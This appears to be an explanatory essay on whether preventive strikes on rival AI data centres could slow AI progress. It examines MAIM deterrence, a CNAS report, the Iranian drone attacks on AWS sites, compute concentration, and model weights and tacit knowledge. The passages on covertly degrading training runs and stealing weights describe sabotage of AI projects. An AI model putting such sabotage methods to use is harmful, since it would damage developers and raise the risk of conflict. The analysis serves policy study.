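# Preventive strikes on AI data centres and the knowledge-diffusion argument against them

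## What a preventive strike on AI data centres would be, and who has raised the idea

A preventive strike on AI data centres would be an attack by one state on the buildings where a rival trains and runs its AI models, to stop that rival from becoming more dangerous later. There is no public record of a state making such an attack for that reason. The idea was raised in a magazine essay about human extinction and, about three years later, in a Washington think tank's report on competition with China. The knowledge-diffusion argument against such strikes is that they would destroy buildings and chips but could not reverse AI progress, because the knowledge behind it would survive and has already spread. Whether this argument is right depends largely on which of the things needed for AI progress are kept inside data centres.

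### What an AI developer needs

A developer needs chips, electricity, data, algorithms and skilled staff to build a leading AI model. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time; "compute" is the usual word for both the chips and the calculations. The data are text, code, images and, increasingly, records of models attempting tasks. The algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure for training it. The staff choose between designs, write the code and keep a training run going when some of its many thousands of chips inevitably fail.

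Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, gives a shorter list in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*: "compute, electricity, and expertise". He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which need enrichment plants and leave radiological signatures. The ingredients of advanced AI exist in dozens of facilities around the world, and the number of facilities is growing.

Only some of these ingredients are in the data centre. The chips and the power supply are there, but a careful developer keeps copies of the data and code in other places, and most of the researchers work in offices elsewhere.

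AI developers use data centres to train models, run them and do research. In training, the developer passes data through the model and, after each batch, slightly adjusts the model weights, the numbers that make up the model. According to *Data Center Warfare*, an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, training clusters contain more than 100,000 GPUs. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that comes to about 150 megawatts, and the article anticipates single training runs that need up to a gigawatt, enough to power a city. Running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks takes about half the power of a training facility, according to the same article. In research, staff test new ideas on small models before they commit a large run to them. A developer with too few chips can test fewer ideas, so a strike could delay new algorithms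 as well as new models.

A strike would not necessarily destroy existing models. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. If the developer has a copy elsewhere, the strike destroys the means of running the model for millions of users, but not the model itself. Nobody can count the copies of an open-weight model, since anyone may download its weights.

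One piece of arithmetic recurs throughout the debate:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If a strike destroys half of a developer's chips, the developer's effective compute immediately falls by half. If its staff later find ways to get twice as much from each remaining chip, effective compute returns to its earlier level, even if none of the destroyed chips have been replaced. The attacker may have found the same improvements in the meantime, and it still has all its chips. Much of the disagreement about strikes is about how fast efficiency can grow before the destroyed chips are replaced, given that finding better algorithms itself takes compute.

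### Prevention, pre-emption and ordinary war

A pre-emptive strike is meant to forestall an enemy attack that the striker believes to be imminent. The textbook case is Israel's air attack on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian forces had massed in Sinai, though historians still disagree about whether Egypt was about to attack. A preventive strike is launched when no attack is imminent, because the striker fears what the other side will be able to do later. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, for example, when Iraq had no nuclear weapon but Israel feared it might build one in the years ahead.

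In nearly every version anyone has described, an attack on a data centre to stop a future AI system would be preventive, like Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, rather than preemptive. The distinction matters partly because lawyers who accept any use of force ahead of an enemy's attack generally require that the attack be imminent. Writers on AI do not always observe it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national-security think tank in Washington, placed "military preemption" at one end of the range of policy options in a commentary (CNAS, 2025). The purpose of that option is to ensure that nobody can build human-level AI, which makes it prevention, since no attack is in prospect.

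Data centres have already been attacked for other reasons. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*. The drones caused structural damage and cut power, and the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. Iran was responding to a US military operation, and its state media justified the attack on the Bahrain site by saying it supported US military and intelligence work. So this was a wartime attack aimed at a facility's current use. It is decent evidence that data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage, as Brookings also concludes, but it doesn't show how such damage affects a country's AI progress.

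It also differs in where the buildings stood. The Modern War Institute notes that the United States and China keep most of their data centres within their own borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. A state would have to attack the Chinese mainland to hit China's.

### From enforcing a ban to winning a race

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, raised the idea in *Time* in March 2023. He expected that if anyone built superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, with anything like current methods, everyone would die. He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exemption for governments or militaries, a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use, and tracking of the chips. If a country outside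 the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike as a last resort, even at some risk of nuclear war. The argument applies to any country, and the ban would also bind the states enforcing it.

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different use for strikes in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They named their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from covertly degrading a training run to physically attacking data centres. The threat is meant to deter such bids, so that nobody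 has to carry it out. MAIM is also partly a forecast. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as a claim that great powers will use force to prevent a rival from gaining sole control of superintelligence, because they will fear for their survival if it does. American data centres are as much at risk under MAIM as Chinese ones.

Jacob Stokes applied the idea to a contest between the United States and China in *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026. Stokes, a national-security official in the Obama administration, is deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific Security Program. His report is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. He supposes that AGI is imminent or already here, without forecasting when it will arrive, and asks what the two countries would then do. He considers a strike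 as one way to stop China from reaching AGI first. Unlike Yudkowsky, Stokes does not object in principle to an American AGI. He asks what Washington should do if it is about to lose, whereas under MAIM each side holds the other back.

### What Stokes recommended and what the headlines made of it

The report's executive summary has nine recommendations. Several are conventional, such as keeping US technology from aiding Chinese AI, opening diplomatic channels with China and with allies, and building a way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. In two unconventional ones, Stokes wants the government to rehearse, in a scenario exercise, "when and how the United States might intervene" to keep AGI out of China's hands, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The words "strike" and "bomb" do not appear in the summary, the introduction,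 or CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), the newsletter in which the think tank promoted the report on 2 September.

Press coverage was blunter. The technology site TechRadar attributed the demand to a former Obama official in the headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents classified the report as an "AI hazard" in a machine-written entry titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*.

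Wilkins's article in the magazine Futurism, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026), quotes Stokes as saying that conventional weapons could destroy data centres. It also quotes a passage on what a "laggard state" might do once its rival has AGI, including sabotage by infiltrators or by cyberattack. The Chinese news site Guancha, drawing on the *South China Morning Post*, reported in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) that Stokes lists diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures, among them preventive strikes before China reaches AGI. According to Guancha, Stokes said at an online event on 3 September that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other bodies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps.

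But the headlines left out Stokes's own view of the option. According to a French report, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he called it the most dangerous course and the one most likely to end in war. The evidence suggests that he thinks the United States should prepare to decide about strikes but has not recommended one, a much weaker position than "bomb Chinese data centres". Still, the exercise he proposes would test "when and how" to intervene, wording that omits "whether", though the "might" that follows softens this a little.

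Two caveats in the executive summary also weaken the case for a strike more than the coverage suggested. Stokes warns that the arrival of AGI may not be a single event or an observable one. A government that plans to strike when its rival is about to reach AGI might therefore not know when to act. He also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to convert it into wealth and military power, and might fail. If he is right, a state would lose less by coming second and so have less to gain from a strike.

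### The reaction in Washington and in China

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, called the idea extremely reckless, partly because it risks war between two nuclear-armed states. Stokes accepts that a strike could drag both countries into full-scale war, according to the Taiwanese outlet i-Media's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026). Hartung also objects to attacking data centres for how China might or might not use them in future. This is an old objection to preventive war, but it is stronger here than it was for reactors, because the chips that could train an AGI system are also used to answer customers' questions and run scientific models. Stokes's call for agencies to define the intelligence they need looks like an attempt to address this, but nobody has yet shown what such intelligence would consist of.

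The Chinese responses came from the press and commentators, not the government. Guancha's writers acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a US government decision. They objected that openly discussing attacks on civilian infrastructure over a technology that does not yet exist creates hostility, and that competition in technology does not justify war. The timing was awkward because, as i-Media noted, the two governments were preparing for their first formal talks on AI safety in the middle of that month.

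Hu Xijin, the former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, went much further. Writing expressly as a private citizen, Hu (2026), in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, argued that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against US bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific and against targets in the United States. He said he did not want a war and that his aim was to make such a strike unthinkable, which is an argument from deterrence. Five days later, Hu (2026), in *胡锡进：美方是真急了，拿出要在AI领域“拼命”的那股邪劲*, acknowledged that the report was not US policy but took it as a sign of how American strategic elites think. One report by one analyst is thin support for that, though it does show that a mainstream think tank could publish the option in 2026.

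### How much delay would be enough

Strategists distinguish delay, which makes a rival reach a capability later, from denial, which keeps the rival from ever reaching it. Yudkowsky's ban has no end date, so its enforcers would need something close to denial, or a readiness to strike again whenever someone rebuilt. MAIM needs only a delay long enough that a state sees no advantage in racing. In Stokes's scenario, the delay must last at least until the United States reaches AGI itself. That might not take long. He cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that American models lead Chinese ones by months, and the danger he has in mind is a surprise breakthrough that overturns this lead.

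A few months' setback could therefore matter a great deal to one of these strategies and hardly at all to another. Before anyone can weigh it against the risk of war, they need to know whether destroying data centres would slow the rival, and if so, by how much and for how long.

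## The case that destroying data centres would slow a rival

People who think a strike would work can accept that a rival's researchers would keep everything they know. Their argument is about what the researchers would have left to work with. In its strongest form it has four steps:

1. Building a leading AI model takes an enormous amount of compute, for the experiments that come first as well as for the final training run.
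2. Most of a country's AI compute sits in a few very large sites, which satellites can see.
3. The country cannot defend those sites against a capable enemy, and would need a long time to replace them.
4. So an attacker who destroyed them would slow the country's AI progress, even if every researcher survived and every paper stayed in print.

Although knowledge spreads, a team that knows exactly how to train a model but has no chips has to wait until it gets some. The evidence that destroying data centres would slow a rival is good if the target is the United States, but patchier if it is China, the country that Stokes and most of his readers have in mind.

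### How much compute a leading model takes

Developers have increased the compute used to train the most notable AI models about fourfold every year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. At that rate, a leading developer whose supply of compute did not grow for a year would end the year with about a quarter of what the next leading model required. A strike could therefore put a rival well behind even if it only stopped the rival's compute from growing for a while.

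*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls compute the dominant factor in AI performance. It cites a correlation of more than 95% between the compute that went into a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. It also notes that performance has improved regularly as compute grew by a factor of a thousand trillion, a pattern described by scaling laws.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers also found better algorithms and data over the same years, and the richest developers had more of everything. Small models can also catch up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has almost 90 times fewer weights than Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks thanks to careful pruning and curation. But matching an existing model is easier than building the first of its kind, which is what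 an attacker would want to prevent. The case for compute still looks strong at the frontier, where, as Hendrycks and his co-authors note, the leading companies spend far more on it than on researchers or data.

### Where the compute is

Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

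Ownership is only a loose guide to location, because each of these companies has many sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* is a better guide. In September 2026, the group's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of all AI compute. The biggest site has about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for its computing equipment alone, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), while San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. "A few sites" therefore understates how widely AI compute is spread across the world, but it is more accurate for one developer's largest training runs, which need either a single giant site or several linked ones.

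The chips in giant data centres give off so much heat that the cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. Epoch AI uses public images and building permits to estimate each site's power, and expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An intelligence agency could presumably do better. But satellite images reveal little about the work going on inside, so an attacker that wanted to stop one particular AI project would also need spies. Epoch AI points out that one data centre may run many jobs at once or serve several customers, and that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find and can add up to a lot of power.

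AI compute is concentrated in the United States, which hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance capacity in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, similarly finds that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

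The figures for China are much less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its estimates as lower bounds because so little is public about the country's computing infrastructure. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains that Epoch AI's estimates of the compute Chinese companies own exclude what they rent abroad. A strike on Chinese soil would not destroy the rented compute.

A rough calculation suggests that China's compute may be spread across many sites. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total. That would put the total at about 2 million, less than twice what the largest American site has today. In November 2026 Epoch AI examined one Huawei data centre and put its capacity at 7% of that American site's, or roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents,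 which is about 4% of China's total. Nobody outside China seems to know whether the country's other large sites are of a similar size, but if they are, destroying one or two would barely slow China, and an attacker would have to hit dozens.

### What a struck country would have to replace

A gigawatt of server capacity costs about $44 billion, including $30 billion for chips and other computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The American sites in Epoch's database take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power, though some of the dates are projections. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and 42 in Germany. The fastest builders are much quicker than average,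 and OpenAI had the first phase of one Texas site running in 13 months.

These are peacetime figures, and none is for China. In an emergency, a government could build faster by waiving permits and giving data centres priority for electricity, though it might have to build under the threat of a second attack. If it had empty buildings with power, it might not need new ones. Epoch AI assumes in its estimates that a site needs only about 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network.

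Chips are probably harder to replace. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and buyers already want more than it can supply. In October 2025 Nvidia reported expected orders worth $500 billion for its two newest families of chips, and by January its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the backlog had grown, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. An American developer that lost its chips would have to outbid other customers for new ones.

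China's position is worse, because US export controls limit what it can buy and its own AI chip industry is small. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output of AI compute to be under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China's whole usable supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

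The best evidence that a strike would hurt China in particular is that the country has few chips and gets new ones slowly. But this evidence depends on a policy that Washington can change. By early March 2026 Nvidia had made about 250,000 of its H200 chips for Chinese customers, IFP reports. An H200 has roughly the peak performance of an H100, so the whole batch, if delivered, would equal about an eighth of China's total AI computing power at the end of 2025. A government seriously considering a strike would presumably stop such sales first, at far less risk.

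The struck country could also make up its losses by reassigning its surviving chips. Most AI chips serve customers or run small experiments, and a government could order their owners to hand them over to its most important project. An attacker would therefore have to destroy enough compute to leave that project short even after it had received those chips.

### How *Superintelligence Strategy* gets from scarce compute to sabotage

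Hendrycks and colleagues use the vulnerability of data centres as one step in a longer argument called MAIM. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, perhaps including some that would let it find or disable its rivals' nuclear forces. A state that lost control of its superintelligence would endanger everybody. In both cases rivals would have reason to fear for their survival, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to act.

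They worry most about superintelligence arriving through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all of the research on the next AI systems. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and a lead of a few months could become permanent.

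Recursive self-improvement would also make the compute argument much stronger. All 10,000 copies of the AI would run on chips, so most of the project's researchers would be AIs running in the data centre. An attack could leave every human researcher unharmed and still remove most of the workforce. Backed-up weights would be of little use without enough chips to run them.

The paper then describes a ladder of increasingly hostile ways a rival could interfere. The lowest rung is espionage. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers steal the model weights or quietly degrade a training run, so that the finished model performs worse than expected and its developers may never learn why. The third is open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and the fourth is physical attacks on the same targets. The top rung is "broader hostilities", which includes attacks on many data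 centres at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls physical attacks "likely unnecessary", since sabotage by hackers would be quieter and less likely to start a war. The paper is therefore weaker support for bombing than its reputation suggests. If China's compute really is spread over dozens of sites, an attack large enough to slow the whole country would belong on the top rung of the escalation ladder, alongside the start of a general war and well above a single strike on one project.

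According to the paper, nothing can currently defend an above-ground data centre against the most advanced missiles, and burying one would be impractical. Construction would take three to five times as long as usual, and the total cost would run to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be a difficult engineering problem, and the developer could hardly enlarge the cavern if it later needed ten times as many chips. Even underground, the site would be vulnerable to spies and hackers, and a rival could sabotage it during construction or threaten something else the state values.

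The delay is the most convincing of these reasons. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, a bunker that opened two years late would have about a tenth of the capacity of the largest sites above ground. A state would therefore struggle to both protect its data centre and keep it at the frontier.

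Instead of burying its data centres, a state could spread its chips over many smaller sites, with some loss of efficiency. The paper says little about this beyond allowing that AI development may need less centralisation, or less compute, in the far future. If that happened sooner, the sites would be harder to find and each would matter less.

### The defence by Hendrycks and Khoja

Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered critics who doubt, among other things, that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They also restated why they think sabotage would work. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most labs have "remarkably lax" security. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Fixing these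 weaknesses would take time and effort that a developer needs to keep up with its competitors.

The claims about hardware fit the figures on cost, building time and chip supply. The claim about security makes it harder to argue that strikes would slow a rival. A lab that cannot keep spies out cannot keep its algorithms and model weights from spreading either, and the knowledge-diffusion argument depends on that spread.

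The critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether any state could get decisively ahead when the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn that small gap into an enormous one. Another critic, David Abecassis, argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years.

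The argument depends heavily on those projections, because it holds only if the recursion is slow enough for a rival to notice and interrupt, yet powerful enough to make a lead of months decisive. A recursion lasting a few months to a few years would meet both conditions. If it finished in a week, a strike would come too late, because no government would have agreed on what to do by then. Nobody has yet observed a full recursion, so the projections remain untested.

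Hendrycks and Khoja also say that the threat could slow a rival even if nobody carried it out. A state that raced ahead anyway would have to divert money and effort from research to protecting its data centres. They hope only to hold off a destabilising bid for superintelligence for "some years", until states have a more stable arrangement that each can verify. But neither their essay nor the original chapter on MAIM estimates how far destroying a data centre would set a developer back.

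### What happened to Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Iranian drones tested part of this reasoning on 1 March 2026, when they damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities. They hit two buildings in the UAE directly, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* quotes the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research body, as saying this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers.

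AWS divides its cloud into regions and each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that should not all fail together. Free Press Journal's *Iran hits Amazon Web Services building in Bahrain* reports that the attack took two of the UAE's three zones offline and stopped or degraded more than 109 services there. People in the area had trouble with banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery. Iran hit the Bahrain site again later in March, and in April a second Bahrain zone failed, which took down the whole AWS region.

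AWS first expected repairs to take months. On 15 September, more than six months after the attack, it announced that it could not recover any data stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and replacing damaged equipment, with no date for full service. Its next update on Bahrain was due in early 2027.

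Most customers were running again long before that. They had restored backups in other AWS regions or copied over whatever data they could still reach, according to an AWS statement quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Only customers with no copy elsewhere lost data for good. An AI developer that kept its model weights in a single region would run the same risk.

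The attack showed that spare capacity nearby may not be enough to keep a cloud region running. AWS had designed the region to survive the loss of one zone, but the damage in Bahrain spread across several, which was more than the design could handle. The UAE is now considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Building underground may be more practical for an ordinary cloud site than for the giant training sites Hendrycks and his co-authors had in mind.

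The attack is still poor evidence about AI research, because these were commercial cloud sites and nobody has reported that a leading developer lost a training run or delayed a model. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS but has not disclosed whether the attack affected it. The strikes also cannot show whether a state could bomb a rival's data centres without the fighting spreading, because Iran was already at war. US and Israeli attacks had just killed its supreme leader, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026).

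Even the length of the outage is hard to interpret. Iran struck the sites several times and AWS was trying to repair them in a war zone, so six months may be longer than the damage alone would require. AWS's customers could also move to working data centres elsewhere, but a developer that lost its largest training site might not find another big enough.

The war may have slowed construction more than the damage itself did. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. In their financial model, the UAE is the most attractive of ten countries for a new AI data centre before the war is taken into account, but it would fall to sixth if a long conflict delayed building by a year and kept insurance expensive. But investors who avoid the Gulf can build in Texas or Finland, so the same chips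 may go elsewhere. China could not move its own data centres out of reach so easily, though its companies already rent some compute abroad.

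## The knowledge-diffusion argument and the kinds of knowledge it rests on

A developer that lost its largest data centre would still employ the people who had designed its models. They would remember how they did it, and they could look up most of what they had forgotten in papers or in files stored elsewhere. The knowledge-diffusion argument starts from this fact and has four premises:

1. What a country can do with AI depends on knowledge as well as on hardware.
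2. Destroying a data centre leaves that knowledge intact.
3. People and institutions outside the data centre also hold the knowledge.
4. Those people and institutions have the means and the will to rebuild.

So, the argument concludes, a strike cannot reverse a country's AI progress.

People have long made a similar argument about nuclear weapons. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie quotes a group of prominent American defence scholars who compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire and concluded that nobody could undo it.

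The claim that AI depends on knowledge as well as hardware is hard to dispute, but it supports both sides of the debate over strikes. Since hardware and algorithmic efficiency multiply each other, a country that loses nearly all of either has very little AI capability left.

The claim that outsiders hold the knowledge is also plausible. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, that only a few countries produce frontier models but that many groups are not far behind. But foreign experts can help a struck country only if they publish what they know or are willing to share it.

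The last premise needs the most support. The "means" to rebuild must include chips and electricity, and advocates of a strike expect the rival to lack chips. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the historian Michael Dennis lists what a country needs to join the nuclear powers: physicists and chemists, but also enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a large construction project. A country can keep all its experts and still be unable to proceed if it lacks the rest.

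A government that feared a strike could prepare for one. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the strategist Karl Mueller recommends spare capacity, some of it in allied countries, and the ability to rebuild quickly. These measures would make the last premise more likely to hold, but Mueller points out that the defender pays most of the cost up front, whether or not anyone ever attacks.

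### Why "cannot reverse" does not mean "cannot slow"

The four premises support the weak conclusion that strikes only cause delay, but not the stronger one that strikes are useless.

Suppose a country is two years away from some capability, and a strike deprives it for one year of the chips it needs. The country would reach the capability up to a year late, even though its researchers would keep all their knowledge and perhaps learn a little more while they waited.

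Hardware has held AI back before. Pruet and colleagues recall that in 2006 researchers thought it very difficult to train a neural network (the type of model behind modern AI) with more than two hidden layers. Six years later a team at the University of Toronto trained one with eight layers that recognised images much better than earlier systems. The team wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by the memory of the GPUs then available and the time they were willing to spend on training. They expected faster chips and more data alone to improve the results. They knew what to do next but could not yet do it, and a strike would put a rival's researchers in much the same position.

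The strong conclusion requires a fifth premise, that the surviving knowledge would make up for the lost hardware so quickly that the delay would not matter. The knowledge could survive without recovery being that fast. Whether the delay would matter also depends on the attacker's aim, since a few months' delay might be enough to win Stokes's race but not to enforce Yudkowsky's ban.

*Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, a modelling study of attacks on compute, supports the weak conclusion. Strikes "can't undo algorithmic progress that has already happened", so a determined state would eventually succeed. In the model, algorithmic progress also shortens the time this takes.

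The word "reverse" is also ambiguous, since a country whose models had no chips to run on would immediately lose the use of them. Defenders of the argument can fairly call this loss temporary, but they would then be conceding that the strike had some effect.

### Published results, private code and training recipes

The second premise, that the knowledge would survive, does not distinguish between kinds of knowledge. An AI developer has at least four: published results, unpublished code and training recipes, model weights, and the practical skill of its staff.

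Published results are the kind of knowledge least vulnerable to a strike. Papers, textbooks and public code are stored on servers and laptops all over the world, so nobody would have to recreate them afterwards. MacKenzie judges that only a social catastrophe could destroy written knowledge of any kind once it has spread widely, and this seems right.

Unpublished code and recipes are more exposed. A training recipe specifies how much of each type of data to use, in what order, and how strongly to adjust the weights at each stage. Developers also keep records of failed experiments, which save staff from repeating them. All of this is easy to copy, because code takes up almost no space and a training set of 20 trillion tokens (fragments of words), at about four bytes each, comes to 80 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard drives. Video and records of models attempting tasks take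 up far more, so a developer might not copy all of them. But the code and the recipe would survive unless the developer, like some AWS customers in the Gulf, had failed to keep a copy in another region.

If a developer did lose every copy of its code, the people who wrote it could probably rewrite it in months, since they would know what it had to do and which designs had worked. The experimental results would be harder to replace. Staff would remember the main lessons but not thousands of measurements, and repeating the experiments would take chips.

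Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what ministers said in a meeting, from technological secrets, which concern how the physical world works. A clever enough person can rediscover a technological secret without stealing anything, and the paper suggests that a good enough AI could too. For example, Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but academics later discovered it independently and published it. Competitors could likewise rediscover an algorithm that exists only in one company's files, even if those files were destroyed.

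Code also leaks. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Andrew Lohn (2026) mentions a leak of Anthropic's code that spring and assumes that people in China had combed through it. The leaked code belonged to a product, so it would not have taught anyone how to train a frontier model, but the leak shows that developers do not control how many copies of their work exist.

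### Model weights

Weights are an unusual kind of knowledge because engineers cannot read them as they would read code, yet they contain the result of the whole training run. This makes them among the most expensive files in the world. Protecting them costs little, since even a trillion weights fit on one hard drive.

A strike in the middle of a training run would be harder to recover from. To resume the run, the developer needs a checkpoint, which contains the weights so far and the running totals that the training procedure uses to adjust them. A checkpoint is usually several times the size of the finished weights, but still small enough to send to another site. If the last checkpoint copied off-site was a week old, the developer would lose a week of training, plus the time it took to find somewhere else to continue.

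Losing every copy would be much worse, since the developer would have to train the model again:

time to retrain = compute the model needs ÷ compute available per month

If the original training run took three months, repeating it would take six months with half the chips and two and a half years with a tenth of them. Better algorithms would shorten this, as would distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Lohn writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet have accused China of using the outputs of American models in this way.

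Weights that survive a strike are of little use without many chips, but a few servers in an ordinary machine room could run one copy of the model. Two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of 25 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. One copy might be enough for a small team of hackers or weapons engineers, and Lohn says that leading models already give a tactical advantage in cyber operations. It would not be enough to serve a country's businesses or to support the 10,000 artificial researchers that Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine. Those researchers would need 250,000 chips if each had a separate copy, though in practice many could share one. A strike on the largest sites could therefore end the mass use of a model while leaving the state with a few copies for its most urgent work.

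Backups help protect model weights from bombs, but each one is another copy that thieves could steal. A developer worried mainly about spies might keep its best model on one isolated network, where a single strike could destroy it, while a developer worried mainly about bombs would store copies at several sites.

Theft might also undo the effect of a strike. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, thinks China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and could stay competitive that way even if its own industry fell behind. Bombing Chinese data centres would not prevent this, because the model would be stolen from American laboratories. An American government worried about Chinese AI would have to secure those laboratories whether or not it planned a strike.

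### Skill that nobody has written down

The last kind of knowledge, tacit knowledge, is the hardest to copy. *Learning to build the bomb*, in *Physics Today*, quotes standard definitions in which explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, and so stored and passed on impersonally, while tacit knowledge has not been put into words and perhaps cannot be. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could teach in writing.

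In AI, tacit skill includes sensing that a training run is about to go wrong, or guessing which result from a small experiment will hold up in a large one. Most of the people and teams with tacit skill work in offices away from the data centre, but the technicians who know a particular building's cooling and wiring work on site, and a strike would endanger them.

Tacit skill would survive the destruction of the building, as the argument's second premise requires. But outsiders who download the papers, or even steal the code, do not acquire that skill, so less of the knowledge has spread to them than the third premise suggests.

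The definitions come from a study of nuclear weapons designers that is still the best evidence on how much tacit skill matters, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995). To investigate whether anyone could build a bomb from written physics alone, MacKenzie and Spinardi held unclassified interviews about how designers work with nearly fifty current and retired weapons laboratory staff, mostly from Los Alamos and Livermore in the United States. They also studied the history of the first bomb and of the countries that built one later.

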